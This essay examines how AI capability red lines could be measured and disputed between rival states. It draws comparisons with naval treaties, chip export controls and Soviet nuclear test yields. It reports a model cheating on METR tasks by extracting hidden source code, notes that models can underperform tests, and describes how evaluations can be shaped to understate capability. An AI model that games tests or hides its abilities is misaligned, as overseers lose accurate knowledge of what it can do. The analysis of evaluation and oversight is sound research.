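The controls did hamper Chinese laboratories, which had to use chips with slower links, then chips with much slower processors, and spend engineering time making up the difference. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He had an interest in saying so, but Chinese companies also bought very large numbers of H20s, which they would be unlikely to have done if they had been free to buy the H100.

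The United States had already had trouble with this kind of metric. During the 1990s it controlled exports of supercomputers by their theoretical speed, in millions of operations per second. Ordinary computers kept overtaking the limit. The definition of a supercomputer began the decade at 195 million operations per second, and by 2002 the main licensing threshold for many countries was 190,000 million. Clustering made the problem worse. In 1994 engineers working for NASA used cheap parts and free software to link sixteen personal computers into one parallel machine, called Beowulf. A buyer who could not get a licence for one fast computer could instead link many slow ones, each far below the threshold. The density rule of 2023 addressed a version of this problem inside a single package, but no limit on individual chips can prevent a buyer from using more of them.

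### How much of the shift the limits caused

As with the AI Act's threshold, bunching just below a limit is a sign of deliberate avoidance. Cruisers of exactly 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, light cruisers with guns of exactly 6.1 inches, and a chip that scores 2,368 against a limit of 2,400 are hard to explain without the limits. The chips are the clearest case because Nvidia made an existing product worse, which no customer had asked for. Without the rules, it would have sold Chinese companies the A100 and the H100.

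The treaty limit explains the design of the cruisers that navies built better than it explains how many they built. The five powers laid down 41 cruisers between the end of the war in November 1918 and April 1925, 19 of them Japanese and ten American (Hansard, 1925). The American ships belonged to a class that the navy had begun before the Washington conference, so navies would have gone on building cruisers without the treaty. Before the conference, most navies were turning to smaller, faster cruisers, and the treaty made the largest permitted size the standard one. Navies might have built bigger cruisers anyway, since Britain already had a few ships of nearly 10,000 tons with 7.5-inch guns. The treaty also freed money that governments would otherwise have spent on battleships.

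The limit had less to do with the growth in warheads than with the other changes. The United States had developed MIRVs in the 1960s, mainly to get through Soviet missile defences, and deployed them two years before SALT I. The Soviet Union would almost certainly have copied them anyway. The freeze may have strengthened the motive, since a country that cannot add launchers can cover more targets only by putting more warheads on each one. Some evidence for this is that both sides went on deploying MIRVs after they agreed in 1972 to keep their missile defences small, which largely removed the original reason for them. But military planners had other reasons to want more warheads, and no one can say how many they would have built without the limit on launchers.

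The limits may also have prevented less than they appear to have. Hall notes that Britain and the United States stayed well below their London quotas for smaller ships until the mid-1930s, partly because their treasuries wanted to save money and partly because they expected the next conference to lower the limits again. In those years, neither navy had immediate plans to reach its ceiling on cruisers. Japan was at or near its limit in every class, so the limits constrained it more, at least on paper.

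A known limit can be useful even when it restrains nobody. Britain signed a separate naval agreement with Germany in 1935, which Hall thinks did nothing to hold down the German fleet. But the British learned from it roughly how large a fleet to expect, and he suggests that this may have stopped them from overestimating the threat and spending money needed for aircraft on battleships.

None of the three cases involved a threat of force. If Japan built too large a cruiser, or the Soviet Union too many silos, the other parties could protest, leave the agreement and build more themselves. Nvidia faced lost sales and legal penalties. Such a company will design chips as close to the limit as its lawyers allow, and it publishes their specifications for customers. A state that expected an attack on its datacentres if it crossed a red line might stay further below the line in case of a mistake, or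 it might hide what it was doing, as Japan did with its overweight cruisers.

The chip rules were also much easier to correct. The Commerce Department could rewrite them without asking China or Nvidia, and did a year after the first version and again eighteen months later. The naval powers took eight years to limit the number of heavy cruisers, and Washington and Moscow took nineteen to go from freezing launchers to signing a treaty that capped total warheads.

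## Shaping the test: who chooses the model, the conditions and the questions

A capability score depends on the test conditions as well as the model, which makes it harder to establish than the weight of a ship. When Japan understated the weight of its cruisers, an inspector with the right equipment could still have found the true figure. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games that nearly every model had failed in March, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). If the red line had been 80%, a target state could have reported a score above or below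 it without falsifying anything.

### The software around the model

The two setups use different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines a harness as the software around a model. This software controls which tools the model can use and what information carries over between requests. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every developer and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted harness uses the developer's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense a long game into a summary. ARC Prize tested September's GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort.

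| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

So one model, tested by one organisation, scored anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9%. The effort setting changed the score by 45 points under the standard harness and by about three under the adapted one. Higher scores did not cost more. The standard run at maximum effort cost about $26,000 and the one with no reasoning nearly $50,000, perhaps because a model that plans less needs more moves. An agreement that fixed the tester's budget would therefore still allow very different scores.

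OpenAI had seen the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that switching on two settings the company uses in its own products raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standardised setup keeps comparisons between developers fair.

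GPT-5.6 scored far below Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, but part of that gap probably came from the harness rather than from weaker reasoning. The gap is therefore weaker evidence that AI abilities are uneven than it first appeared.

A uniform harness makes sense for ranking companies, but a declaring state wants to know what a rival's model can do inside the rival's own software. The rival's engineers are the ones who know how to set that up. OpenAI published its settings because it wanted a higher score, whereas a government trying to stay under a limit would have no reason to publish its own.

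### Elicitation and repeated attempts

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance, and the harness is only part of it. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and colleagues (2023) surveyed ways to improve a finished model, such as giving it tools, writing better prompts or training it a little further. They expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would have raised the score by the same amount. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. The models are now old, and most of the techniques were tested on benchmarks that suited them, so the figures may overstate the typical gain. They still imply that two competent teams could test the same model and get results that look a model generation apart.

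The number of attempts matters too. If a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt, a test that allows one attempt will usually record a failure. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 65%, and with fifty it is over 99%. An attacker who can keep trying unnoticed needs to succeed only once, so the one-attempt score badly understates the danger.

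*OpenAI Learns to Limbo* reports that many OpenAI researchers consider it meaningless to compare models without stating a token budget. They were explaining why OpenAI had no model as large as Anthropic's Mythos, and argued that a smaller model could match it by running for longer. The argument was convenient for OpenAI, but a red line does need to specify a token budget as well as a score.

### Which version and which runs

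Somebody also has to decide which model the testers get. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI for dangerous capabilities, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied both the final model and a "railfree" version. The name suggests a copy without the usual safeguards. Safeguards can distort the results of a hacking or virology test, because a model that refuses to answer scores zero even if it could answer correctly.

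Public leaderboards show what can happen when developers choose which version of a model is tested. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in April 2025 ranked second. Meta had tuned it for conversation, and the public version later ranked about 32nd. Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the Llama 4 release, and that a few large companies could try many variants and publish only the best result. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, and the site's operators disputed parts of the study. Still, publishing only the best of several results inflates a score even when the variants are equally good. If a score varies by chance with a standard deviation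 of four points, the best of ten such entries will average about six points above the typical one.

The worst of the ten will average about six points below it, and a state near a red line would submit that one.

Even after the model and the harness are settled, testers have to decide which runs count. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. A task's length is how long a skilled person would need to do it. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on these tasks, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's usual practice is to count cheating runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding those runs gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. A limit of 40 hours, a working week, would have fallen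 between the first two, so whether the model crossed it would have depended on how testers treated cheating.

### Who writes the questions

The choice of questions can move a score as much as the choice of harness. Take the earlier limit of 60 tasks out of 100 on an agreed hacking test. Suppose the target state's model solves 80% of the tasks that involve only code and 30% of those that also require reading diagrams. If the test has 70 code-only tasks and 30 with diagrams, the model solves 65 and crosses the line. With 50 of each, it solves 55 and stays below. Negotiators could defend either mix as realistic, and a government that knew its model's weaknesses would know which one to argue for, while its rival would have to guess.

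Publishing the questions lets developers prepare a model to score higher or lower on them. On the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3's public games and 7.8% on the official leaderboard, which uses games that ARC Prize does not publish. Some of that difference may be because the public games are easier. Keeping the questions secret would help, but the target state would then have to trust whoever held them.

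### Who wants a low score

Companies usually push scores up. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9%. A state worried about a red line would quote 62.7% for the same model, or 17.5% if the agreement let it choose the effort setting.

Companies already have some reason to prefer low scores on tests of dangerous abilities. Many have published frontier safety policies, which commit them to stronger security or safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of, say, skill with biological weapons. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quotes METR's Lawrence Chan on how laboratories have implicitly relied on low benchmark scores to justify releasing their models. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, worried that nobody was checking the argument closely. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments”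 for Extreme Security*, distinguishes two things a company might mean when it publishes a low score: it may have explored what the model can do, or it may have given the model harder and harder tasks until it failed. The second gives some reason to believe that the company has found the model's limits, while the first gives very little. Painter thought company reports easily shifted from one meaning to the other.

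If a model breaks into a test network, that proves it has the skill, but if it fails, either it lacks the skill or the testers didn't bring the skill out, and the score is the same in both cases. A red line requires the target state to show that its model can't do something, which is harder than showing that it can.

A small case from Anthropic shows how a developer may describe a number close to an awkward round figure. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just below two and calling it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which had read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's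 wording was defensible, and the company thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it faced no threat of having its datacentres bombed if the number reached two, as a state subject to a red line might.

Models can also score below their real ability, with or without their developer's knowledge. But a target state would probably prefer to put little effort into the test. It can give its model a basic harness, one attempt and a modest budget, and report the result accurately. An inspector who objects has to find a better setup to prove that one exists. The state loses nothing, because it can draw out the full capability later, when it wants to use the model.

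### Models that outsiders have not tested

All of this assumes that the strongest model reaches a tester. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since a company may use a model internally long before selling it. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, was mainly worried about a model escaping its developer's control. A rival government would worry about what the developer, or the developer's government, was doing with the model before release.

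Internal use can also reveal things that tests do not. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it gave some of its staff limited access to a model trained for very long tasks, saw failures that its existing tests had missed, and suspended access. Because the company had watched the model work, it could then write new tests, while an outside inspector with a fixed benchmark would have had only the old ones.

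Outsiders have begun to get access to unreleased models, but only when developers invite them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. A state with a secret laboratory would not offer such access.

### What evaluators can see in late 2026

In October, Anthropic went further and announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as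 customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR's report of 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came with broader limits. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say what kind of evidence was missing. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and one of its measurements, based on benchmark scores, gave a figure of 1.9 times. Different ways of analysing the same scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Automated AI research is the main red line in MAIM, so a declaring state would want a number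 close to this one. Although the evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic at its invitation, readers still cannot check most of the evidence that persuaded them.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations, each with access limited to an agreed question. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work.

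Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of the Apollo agreement. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. It can also ask assessors to delay publication. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had promised employee-level access in September. According to both Mowshowitz and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot falls short of that. It is still an improvement on June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR said that OpenAI had not altered its conclusions, but warned readers against treating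 the evaluation as formal oversight.

There is no standard for who chooses the model, the conditions and the questions. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report, or who should pay them.

### If the host were a rival government

These arrangements work, to the extent they do, because the host wants others to believe the evaluator. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its harness. A government facing sabotage would have the opposite interest, and would probably admit inspectors only under pressure, and only to a building it chose.

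Redaction would also be a bigger problem. Anthropic said that it removed information that could help other AI developers. An inspector sent by a rival state in effect works for another AI developer, so the same reason would justify redacting almost everything worth seeing. Under MAIM, the inspector's government has also threatened to sabotage the datacentre, so even a target state with nothing to hide would have good reason not to give that government's staff laptops and a network login.

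Inspectors would also learn less from interviews. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues, but a scientist in a state laboratory might go to prison for telling a foreign inspector about a second, stronger model. OpenAI's rule on attestation would not help, because the attestation would come from the government under inspection.

METR's right to say that something is missing would still have some value, because the declaring state would at least learn what its inspectors could not see. But governments hide military research for many reasons, so a refusal would not prove that the target state had crossed the line. Delays would also do more harm. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to 100% in about eight months, and a report held back for even part of that time could describe a model the target state had already replaced.

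### What limits the manipulation

A state cannot easily hide what a model can do if anyone can use it. Once a company sells a model or publishes its weights, outsiders will compete to get the most out of it, often for publicity. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, says it got 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with Claude Opus 5, against 30.16% on the official leaderboard. It was advertising its product, and if it used the public games, the two figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, a declaring state could rely on a good deal of free elicitation like this. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their models, so American testers can run those models on their own machines under any conditions they like.

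Commercial pressure also discourages companies from understating what their models can do. Meta tried 27 variants to look better, and OpenAI wrote a long public explanation of why a score of 7.8% was unfair to its model. If a government ordered its leading companies to look weak, they would lose customers, investors and probably staff. The government might also dislike looking weak itself.

A suspiciously low score would stand out as well. METR could not get a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it used the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. A declaring state could check a rival's declared model in a similar way, by comparing it with the rival's earlier models and with the chips and researchers the rival is known to have. But METR got the other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and a trend drawn from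 released models is weak evidence about a system built in secret for a military purpose.

For those systems the declaring state would have to rely mostly on spies. Their job is harder if the target state never runs a demanding test, because then there is no second set of results to steal. But without such a test, the target state's generals would not know what their model could do. A government that meant to depend on the model in a war would therefore have to test it properly somewhere, and the engineers who ran the test would know that the declared score was too low.

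## Disputing what the number shows

Even if a test takes place under conditions both governments accept and the result is above the limit, the target state can still dispute what the result means. A driver who fails a breath test has the same options. The driver can dispute the test's calibration by saying that the machine converts breath alcohol into blood alcohol wrongly, or its validity by saying that people with that much alcohol in their blood can drive safely. The driver can also dispute the authority of the police reading and insist on a blood test by an independent doctor. Each of these objections is sometimes correct, but a drunk driver can also raise them.

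### Calibration: the size of Soviet nuclear tests

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for more than a decade about how to calibrate a single-number limit. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which they signed in July 1974, banned underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons. A kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 13 kilotons. The US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, but both governments promised to respect the limit in the meantime.

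Americans could not take measurements at the Soviet test sites, so they estimated yields from the explosions' seismic waves. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for the US Congress, describes the method. Seismologists measured the size of the first waves to reach stations more than 2,000 kilometres away, took the logarithm, adjusted for distance and averaged the results across stations. This gave a magnitude, as for an earthquake, which they converted into a yield with a formula based mostly on American explosions in Nevada.

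Analysts could not apply the Nevada formula directly to Soviet tests because the geology was different. The rock deep beneath Nevada is hot and possibly partly molten, and it absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold, solid rock that transmits the waves well. A Soviet explosion therefore registered a higher magnitude at distant stations than an American one of the same yield, and analysts had to subtract a correction before using the formula.

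The US government kept its own constants secret, but *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives a formula for large explosions in Nevada: log₁₀ Y = 1.25m − 4.95, where Y is the yield in kilotons and m is the magnitude. The largest Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk after the treaty had a magnitude of about 6.2. Without a correction, the formula gives a yield of 10^2.8, or 631 kilotons, more than four times the limit. Subtracting a correction of 0.45 lowers the magnitude to 5.75 and the yield to 173 kilotons.

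| Correction subtracted from a magnitude of 6.2 | Implied yield |
|---|---|
| None | 631 kilotons |
| 0.2 (the US government's choice in 1977) | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 (Evernden and Marsh's lower bound) | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 (Evernden and Marsh's best estimate for Semipalatinsk) | 173 kilotons |
| 0.5 | 150 kilotons |

Each extra 0.1 of correction lowers the estimate by a quarter, so the same reading from perfectly working seismometers could show either a flagrant violation or none, depending on the correction.

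In 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Evernden and Marsh trace this charge to the correction. They write that Defense Department studies had demonstrated the difference between the sites in the early 1970s, but that the government did not accept it until 1977, and then chose too small a figure and never explained why. *Lies that stopped a test ban* goes further and argues that the accusations were known to be false from the start. The Office of Technology Assessment gives a milder account, in which panels of seismologists kept recommending a larger correction and the government raised it several times. The record would look much the same whether the government was lying or just slow to accept the science.

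Besides the correction, the evidence included a rise in the magnitudes of the largest tests at Semipalatinsk, from about 5.8 to 6.2 in the years after 1976. If Moscow had at first tested right up to the limit, the rise meant that it later went over. But Moscow may instead have moved larger tests there from its Arctic site, Novaya Zemlya. Conservative critics were already sure that it had cheated. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated Soviet violations as a fact and a reason to demand much stricter verification.

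Individual readings also varied by chance. Officials often described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that a 150-kiloton explosion would read between 75 and 300 kilotons 95% of the time. A country that tested exactly at the 150-kiloton limit would appear to break it about half the time. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 read above 150 kilotons, depending on the method, and so did about the same number of American tests when analysts treated them the same way. The evidence used to accuse the Soviet Union would therefore have implicated the United States as well.

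Seismologists could also check the correction using an explosion's surface waves, which largely bypass the hot rock under Nevada. Evernden and Marsh found that without a correction, the usual method gave yields three to four times as large as surface waves did for the same Soviet explosions. Corrections of 0.35 for Novaya Zemlya and 0.45 for Semipalatinsk made the two methods agree.

Even so, Evernden and Marsh's figures put the largest tests at about 175 kilotons on average. They suspected a small error in the formula or the correction rather than cheating. Lynn Sykes and colleagues, whose results the Office of Technology Assessment reprints, used a correction of only 0.35 and got an average of about 150 kilotons for the six largest tests. That correction would give 230 kilotons in Evernden and Marsh's formula, so the two teams must have differed in other parts of the calculation. A treaty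 that fixed the correction but not the formula would still have left room to dispute the yields.

### Measuring at the test site

The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields on site with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb's hole and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable, and engineers calculate the yield from how fast the working part shortens. An error of one metre in the distance between the holes changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The method also requires the host to let foreigners and their equipment into a nuclear test site.

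The two governments tried this in 1988, when Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August and American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk in September. Each side could then compare the yield it had measured on the other's territory with the waves its own distant stations had recorded from the same explosion. The experiments confirmed that the difference between the sites was real. Because the rock had not changed, seismologists could also use the results to reinterpret old recordings. A formula they later fitted to explosions of announced yield, including Soviet ones, puts a Semipalatinsk test of magnitude 6.2 at about 150 kilotons.

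In September 1990 the Senate approved the treaty unanimously, ending a debate of nearly a decade, according to van der Vink and Paine. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiments. They were probably not the whole reason, because relations had improved a great deal by then and Moscow would hardly have admitted American engineers otherwise. But the Soviet offer was some evidence of compliance, since a government that had been cheating for years would have been unwise to help its rival recalculate the size of its past tests.

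This could have happened much earlier. The treaty already provided for the two sides to exchange geological data and the yields of two calibration explosions from each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. The Senate held back partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough, so it lacked the data that might have resolved its doubts. Sceptics might have rejected the data anyway, because the treaty included no independent check on the yields each side would declare.

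The difference between 150 and 175 kilotons probably mattered little to the military balance. A modern nuclear weapon uses a small explosion, the primary, to set off a larger one. Evernden and Marsh argue that the primary is the critical part to test and that its yield is perhaps 10 to 30 kilotons, far below the limit. They see no technical advantage for the Soviet Union in testing at 175. The two governments argued for years about how to read the metric, although even a perfect reading would have revealed little about what worried them. Both kept developing new warheads under the treaty.

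### Validity: SWE-bench Verified

Measuring a quantity more accurately cannot settle a dispute about whether it is the right quantity to measure. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows how such a dispute might arise with AI. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model gets a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, and it has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older collection and removed the bad ones. It became a standard measure of programming ability, and OpenAI considers tracking such ability an important part of its framework for dangerous capabilities. A government that feared automated AI research could easily have tied a red line to it.

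By February 2026 the benchmark had lost its value, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the questions. Its engineers audited 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved reliably, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In one problem, the hidden tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another, the description covered one fault, but the tests checked for repairs to three.

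The models had also seen some of the answers. The problems and their official fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of problems or their fixes. Gemini could do this when given only a problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve as written.

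Memorised answers make a score too high and faulty tests make it too low, so nobody can tell which way the total is wrong. A score of 80.9% means about 404 solved problems. If the model failed all 82 of the flawed ones, it solved 404 of the other 418, or 97%. If it passed all 82 from memory, it solved only 322 of the others, or 77%. Even this range assumes the other problems are sound and the model had not memorised any of them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which earlier put the share of bad problems at 5 to 10%, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

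If a red line were set at 75% and a target state's model scored 81%, that state's diplomats could cite true statements by OpenAI to argue that the model had memorised answers and was weaker than it looked. The declaring state could cite other true statements in the same document to argue that faulty tests were hiding how strong the model was.

OpenAI was easy to believe because it admitted that its own model owed part of its score to memory. Under a red line, the same admission would help a state that made it, so it would be much weaker evidence of honesty.

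The target state's behaviour would reveal more. If it had objected to the test before its own model came near the limit, applied the same objection to its rival's scores, and offered to sit a new test with unseen questions, it would probably be sincere. A state that first objected the week its model scored 81% would seem less sincere, but it might still be right. People often find a test's faults only when a surprising result makes them look. OpenAI, for example, ordered its audit because progress had slowed.

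A state acting in bad faith would only need to prolong this argument while its engineers worked on the next model. Replacing the test takes time, and the replacement may have similar faults. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but said that its models had seen some of that one too, though much less.

### Authority: who measures the gap with China

The US government already tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its first such evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found that the Chinese models lagged behind. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying the results made clear that "American AI dominates". The announcement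 also describes CAISI as a key part of the effort to advance American leadership in AI. Beijing would not accept an organisation with that job as a referee, even if its measurements are sound.

CAISI's later work shows how much a model's measured standing depends on the choice of tests. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in the spring of 2026 with results that put it roughly level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) ran its own tests and concluded that the model was about eight months behind. It did not accuse DeepSeek of inventing results, and it reproduced the company's result on one benchmark, GPQA-Diamond. The table compares V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models it appeared to match in DeepSeek's results.

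| Benchmark in CAISI's evaluation | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (translating programs, unpublished) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles, not public) | 46% | 63% |

V4 Pro keeps up on science and mathematics but falls well behind on hacking and on the two tests whose questions are not public. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, which is a good answer to the suspicion that it picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It still chose to give five fields equal weight, and a different weighting would have given a different number of months.

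CAISI also built PortBench itself and has not published it. Secrecy keeps developers from training on the questions, which protects the test against disputes over validity. But it can worsen a dispute over authority, because neither DeepSeek nor Beijing can check whether the questions are fair. Moscow likewise could not check the classified constants in the American formula for yields.

Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government appears to have answered CAISI's estimate directly, but Chinese media have offered other figures. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), an article in the state newspaper, put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at around 3%, the smallest on record. That figure could be consistent with a lag of several months. On SWE-bench Verified, where the best score had been rising by about one percentage point a month, a model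 three points behind would be about three months behind. A government could therefore quote the percentage to play down the gap or the months to stress it.

Estimates from American think tanks are also disputed in China. A report from the Center for a New American Security in Washington put China's lag at 3 to 12 months and recommended that the US government publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. A Chinese journal translated the report and told readers in an introduction that it reflected American conjecture and did not represent objective facts, as Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) shows.

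Bringing in a second government might help. In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their main benchmark, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Agreement between two institutes makes a simple mistake less likely, but Beijing would hardly consider Britain, an American ally, neutral. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also warns that the model's overall hacking score is less certain than the others because it rests on this one benchmark.

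Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the private testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its general index in October. The models and measures differ in each case, but within six months someone could have read that China was eight months behind, 3% behind, or ahead of one of the best American models.

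Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, the most likely subject of a red line, was also in doubt. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot had deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, while Franzen listed software security among its strengths. Both could be true, since a developer can train a model to find flaws but refuse to exploit them. The US government would want to know whether the limit could be removed. Moonshot promised to publish the model's weights in November, which would let American testers check.

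### Agreeing on a reading before a crisis

The argument over Soviet yields became easier to settle once both sides had accepted a method, tried it together and seen each other's data. *RMS Lg as a Yield Estimator in Eurasia. Part 1* describes how Soviet seismic recordings reached American researchers through the testing talks. *Multivariate Seismic Calibration for the Novaya Zemlya Test Site* (1992) used Soviet yields for more than 40 explosions there to check earlier estimates.

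An agreed method for AI would have to cover the questions, the software around the model, the token budget and the treatment of cheating. The raw data would be the full record of what the model did on each task. For example, METR's three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol all came from one evaluation. A rival government with only the lowest figure might suspect fraud, but with the records it could see that the figures differed because of how cheating was counted.

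A joint exercise could start with models whose weights are already public. American and Chinese testers would each put the same questions to the same American and Chinese models on their own machines, then compare results. If the scores differed, they could find out why while no datacentre was at risk. Neither side would have to admit the other to a laboratory, so the exercise would be much easier to arrange than the experiments of 1988.

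It would also settle less, because hacking ability has no common unit. Both governments measured explosions in kilotons, a unit of energy, so they only had to agree on how many kilotons an explosion released. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI took this to mean that it could attack small, poorly defended systems on its own, once someone had given it access. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately included a route through it. Two governments could agree on every detail of that test and still disagree about the danger to a real power grid.

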